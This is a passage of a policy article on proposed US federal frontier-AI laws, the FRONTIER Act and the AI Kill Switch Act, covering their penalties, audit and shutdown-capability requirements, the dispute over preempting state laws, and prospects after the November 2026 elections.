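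#### Penalties, standards and durability

A developer that leaves the June framework breaks no law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could pay up to $1 million a day for breaking the ordinary reporting rules and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The Kill Switch Act has fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

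Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also know more about what officials expect of them. Large developers would publish their safety plans and annual audits, and the very largest would need a licensed outside assessor to report on them at least every six months. Companies could comment on the minimum requirements before they took effect. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish the tests behind an emergency order, so some of the secrecy around the June framework could remain. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the government would have no power to refuse a complete filing.

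The Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. These companies would have to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models, and orders to do so would have to be proportionate to the danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let officials check compliance through audits and on-site inspections.

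Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is good, because a model can do a lot of damage in the time a cabinet secretary takes to consult two colleagues. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to keep a working off switch, since they could use it without waiting for an order.

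Any of these bills would remain law after the President who signed it left office. A later administration could enforce it weakly, but could not repeal it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption is the most contested part of the federal bills. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argued in June that fifty state laws would make the country fall behind China. Unions and safety groups attacked the earlier draft, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called restricting states in this way "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

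The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects than that draft's, but it has no expiry date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The bill would also let their attorneys general sue developers for breaking the federal rules, as a substitute for the states' own frontier laws. Its ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers could cause trouble, because it does not say whether a duty that California already enforces is new. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which suggests that the sponsors mean to replace them.

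Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The company's draft law fits that position only if it counts as a strong federal law. After safety advocates objected, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

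### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Neither house appears to have passed the bill by early December. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it after 3 January 2027.

Democrats won both houses in November and will control them from January. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

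The result makes binding duties easier to pass but preemption of state laws harder, because Democrats have largely resisted weakening the safeguards in states such as California and New York. Trump wants preemption and can veto a bill without it. The most likely deal would trade federal duties for limits on state law, as the FRONTIER Act already does. That act's six original sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for disclosure and outside audits among both large developers and safety advocates. Trump has not ruled out a law, and the Accord he signed allows for writing its steps into law.

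New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress meets. Once developers have paid to comply with it, its defenders will be able to ask for more in exchange for giving it up.
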